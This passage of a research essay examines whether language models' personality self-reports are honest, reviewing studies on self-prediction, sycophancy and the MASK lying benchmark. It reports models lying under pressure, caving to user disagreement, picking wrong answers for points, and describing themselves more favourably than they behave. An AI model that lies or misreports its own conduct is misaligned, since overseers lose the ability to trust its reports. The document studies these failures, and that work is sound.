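The true score has dropped out of the calculation, as two invented models show. One has a true conscientiousness score of 4.6 and reports it correctly both by default and under the honest instruction. The other has a true score of 3.2 but overstates it by 1.4 points in both conditions, so it also scores 4.6 each time. If both models score 4.9 when faking good and 1.5 when faking bad, each model's default score lies 0.91 of the way from its fake-bad score to its fake-good score. Because all four scores are the same for both models, no calculation from them can distinguish the accurate model from the one that overstates its score.

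A lower honest score is also ambiguous. If it were 4.0, the request might have removed 0.6 points of flattery, or it might have led an accurate model to understate its virtues because modest answers sound candid.

Human studies have the same problem, but psychologists can use outside evidence. Topping and O'Gorman, for example, collected ratings from people who knew the students. Researchers who study models need a substitute for T, and they first have to decide what would count as conscientious behavior in a model. Each substitute tried so far has its own weaknesses.

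### Comparing self-reports with behavior

If default self-reports are accurate, they should help predict what models do. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire, then tested their behavior. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing rewards against penalties. Other tasks measured social bias, sycophancy, and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction expected from human research, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

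Qwen3-235B was an exception, with 82 percent of its associations in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, but their confidence intervals included 50 percent. A single exception among 12 models is hard to interpret.

A weak correlation between a model's self-reports and its behavior is evidence against accurate reporting, but two things weaken it. First, the researchers analyzed each model across three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. A model that was consistently agreeable and always reported this correctly would vary little on either measure, so the two would show little correlation. Second, the comparison assumes that traits lead to the same behavior in models as in people. In people, for example, agreeableness goes with giving in to others' opinions, but a model could be warm toward users and still stick to its answers.

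Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, avoided the second problem by matching the behavior closely to the questionnaire. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements as claims about the advice a model gives, then built 2,262 everyday dilemmas from them. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all ten people who judged the dilemma preferred waiting.

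The comparison with self-reports used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so that an obviously correct answer would not hide the model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

However, the midpoint of the rating scale is not equivalent to the 50 percent mark. Someone who is seldom impulsive might still choose the impulsive option in many finely balanced dilemmas. Across the full set, people chose it about 42 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from comparing models, because self-ratings often failed to predict which ones would show more of a trait. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice of that kind, and for some traits the relationship was negative.

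The researchers also required a definite recommendation in no more than two sentences, because models otherwise tended to present both options. Their results concern advice given under that constraint and may not apply to how a model carries out its own tasks. Still, these results and the weak link Contreras found between self-ratings and observed behavior make it hard to treat a favorable default profile as accurate without further evidence. The findings don't establish whether an inaccurate profile comes from self-presentation or from a stock description.

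### Asking models to predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the stock description directly. They measured nine models on nine behavioral evaluations, running three of them both with and without reasoning. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user disagreed, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. They then described the situation to the models and asked how often they would take the action ("Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you...").

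They also asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. If a model has information specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about AI agents in general do. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, which reflects whether a model's predictions are higher where the behavior is more common.

| Source of the prediction | From a description | From the actual test items |
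|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

When the models saw the actual items, their predictions about themselves correlated about as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with their own (0.27). This strongly supports the stock description, at least for behavior of this kind.

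Asking models about themselves did change the level of their answers. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave figures 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is desirable, they gave figures 7 points higher for themselves. The models appear to give a stock description, adjusted in their own favor. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

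When models give a lower figure for themselves than for AI agents, the lower figure isn't always less accurate. On a test of whether models would choose a wrong answer that scored higher, their predictions for themselves averaged 2 points below their actual rate, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points above it. On a test of misuse under pressure, however, they understated their own rate by 42 points. The two questions may also lead to different kinds of answer. Models often answered "Would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not", entered as zero), but answered the question about AI agents with an estimate of frequency.

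One result is harder to explain without some form of self-presentation. When the prompt spelled out that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75 percent to 0, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44 to 8 percent. Across the smaller models, predictions tracked actual behavior slightly less well with the fuller description, though they should have become more accurate if it had only helped the models understand the question.

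Blandfort and Pawar also had an optional request for candor, which asked models for "how you would actually act" and not what the researcher might want to hear. They treated it as a setting to tune and did not report results with and without it. Choosing the better setting in hindsight for every smaller model and evaluation would have raised the average correlation by only 0.07, so the request probably did little to help models identify where they misbehave. It might still have made their answers less flattering overall, which a correlation would not show.

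Other ways of encouraging candor generally did no better. In one, the model reported only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behavior. A slang prompt suggesting that models do this all the time produced useful answers from one model on one evaluation, but not from the others tested.

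The comparison with AI agents would be easy to add to an instructed-faking study. The model would rate items such as "Pay attention to details" once for itself and once for a capable AI assistant. Matching profiles would suggest that the model is applying a stock description of AI assistants to itself. But that description can also be correct for a typical model, so the comparison is most informative on traits where models' behavior differs.

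### Separating belief from statement

A model can describe itself wrongly because it doesn't know its own tendencies or because it has more accurate information but says something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated these possibilities for factual claims, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. They asked each model about a claim three times in a neutral way, and added two indirect questions if the claim was yes-or-no. In a separate prompt, they put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement. They counted its statement under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted a belief the model had expressed consistently.

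The benchmark has 1,500 examples, and the researchers tested 30 models. Among ten prominent models from early 2025 or before, the share of examples that produced a lie ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6 percent of cases. Asking two older Llama models to be honest raised the share of examples without a lie by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. This is better evidence that such a request can work, although the models still lied in many examples.

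The method is hard to apply to personality traits. A fake-good instruction can replace the pressure, but the neutral answer can't be taken as the model's belief, because a model asked whether it pays attention to details may already be describing itself too favorably. This is less of a problem with a question about the poverty rate, where the answer hardly reflects on the model.

An indirect question might get around this. The researcher could remove anything that identifies the author from the model's past work, then ask the model to rate how careful that author was. Suppose it gives the author 3 out of 7 and itself 6. It can evidently recognize careless work, yet it describes itself as careful. This still wouldn't prove that the model is hiding anything, because a model in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier work. Blandfort and Pawar found that showing models their measured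 behavior in other situations raised the correlation between their predictions and their actual behavior from 0.04 to 0.19, while a different model reading the same records reached 0.28.

A fairer test would therefore show the model its own record and then repeat the questionnaire. If the scores fall to match the record, lack of information was at least part of the problem. If the model summarizes the record correctly but still gives itself a 6, self-presentation becomes more plausible as an explanation. Blandfort and Pawar warn that an invented answer, a sincere but second-hand self-description and a consistent misreport can look the same from outside.

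### Models with known traits

Researchers can also create the truth before they ask about it. Okada and colleagues did this for assigned roles, and training can give the model itself a known tendency. A researcher could train one copy of an open model on careful work and another on careless work, with no statements about character in the training data. After confirming that the copies behave differently on new tasks, the researcher would give both the questionnaire under all four instructions. There are three main outcomes to look for:

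- Both the default and honest scores differ between the copies in the right direction. This supports accurate reporting.
- The default scores are equally favorable, but the careless copy's honest score is much lower. This is the clearest evidence for built-in self-presentation, because the model can report the tendency and usually doesn't.
- Both scores are equally favorable for the two copies. This leaves a stock description or self-presentation that the honest instruction failed to remove.

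A 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, cited by Blandfort and Pawar, reports that language models are aware of behaviors they have learned, which gives some reason to expect that models could pass such a test. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, the improvement in self-prediction did not extend broadly to other tests, and the training also changed the behavior. The researcher therefore needs to measure the trained copies directly instead of assuming they match the training data.

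### What the shift measures whatever its cause

A defender of instructed faking can reply that it measures how easily an instruction can move a score and was never meant to reveal a model's true traits. That measurement is useful whatever causes the shift. If one sentence in a prompt can raise a model's conscientiousness score by two points, nobody should use that score to choose between models whose prompts might differ. A researcher can reach this conclusion without knowing how conscientious the model really is. Psychologists defend the design in much the same way.

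This reply is right about large shifts, but a small shift doesn't make a score trustworthy, since stable answers can still be uninformative. The cause of a shift also affects what the researcher should do next. If the model is only obeying instructions, keeping impression instructions out of the prompt may be enough to prevent the shift. If the model adjusts its answers to any audience it can identify, the researcher also has to control what the prompt reveals about who will read the answers.

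The table lists results a researcher might get, the explanations each leaves open, and a test that would narrow them down.

| Result | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift under explicit instructions, little under implicit framing | Obedience; failure to recognize the incentive | Ask separately which answers the audience would prefer, and test an arbitrary target profile |
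| Large shift under implicit framing | Skill at self-presentation; a stock picture of someone in that role | Keep the role the same and change what the audience wants |
| Default and fake-good scores both at the end of the scale | Ceiling, alone or with any other explanation | Add items with room to improve |
| Default close to fake-good with room to spare, and honest score the same as default | Built-in self-presentation; accurate report; stock description | Ask the same items about AI assistants in general, and measure behavior |
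| Default close to fake-good, and honest score clearly lower | Flattery that the request reduced; modesty that the request produced | Check which score better matches behavior |
| Same profile for itself and for AI assistants in general | Stock description; accurate report by a typical model | Compare models whose behavior differs on the trait |
| Self-description better than measured behavior | Built-in self-presentation; an inaccurate stock description; lack of information | Show the model its own record and repeat the questionnaire, or use copies with trained traits |
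| Little shift under any instruction | Resistance to faking; refusal to comply; answers unrelated to the items | Read the raw replies, and check whether the scores follow assigned traits |
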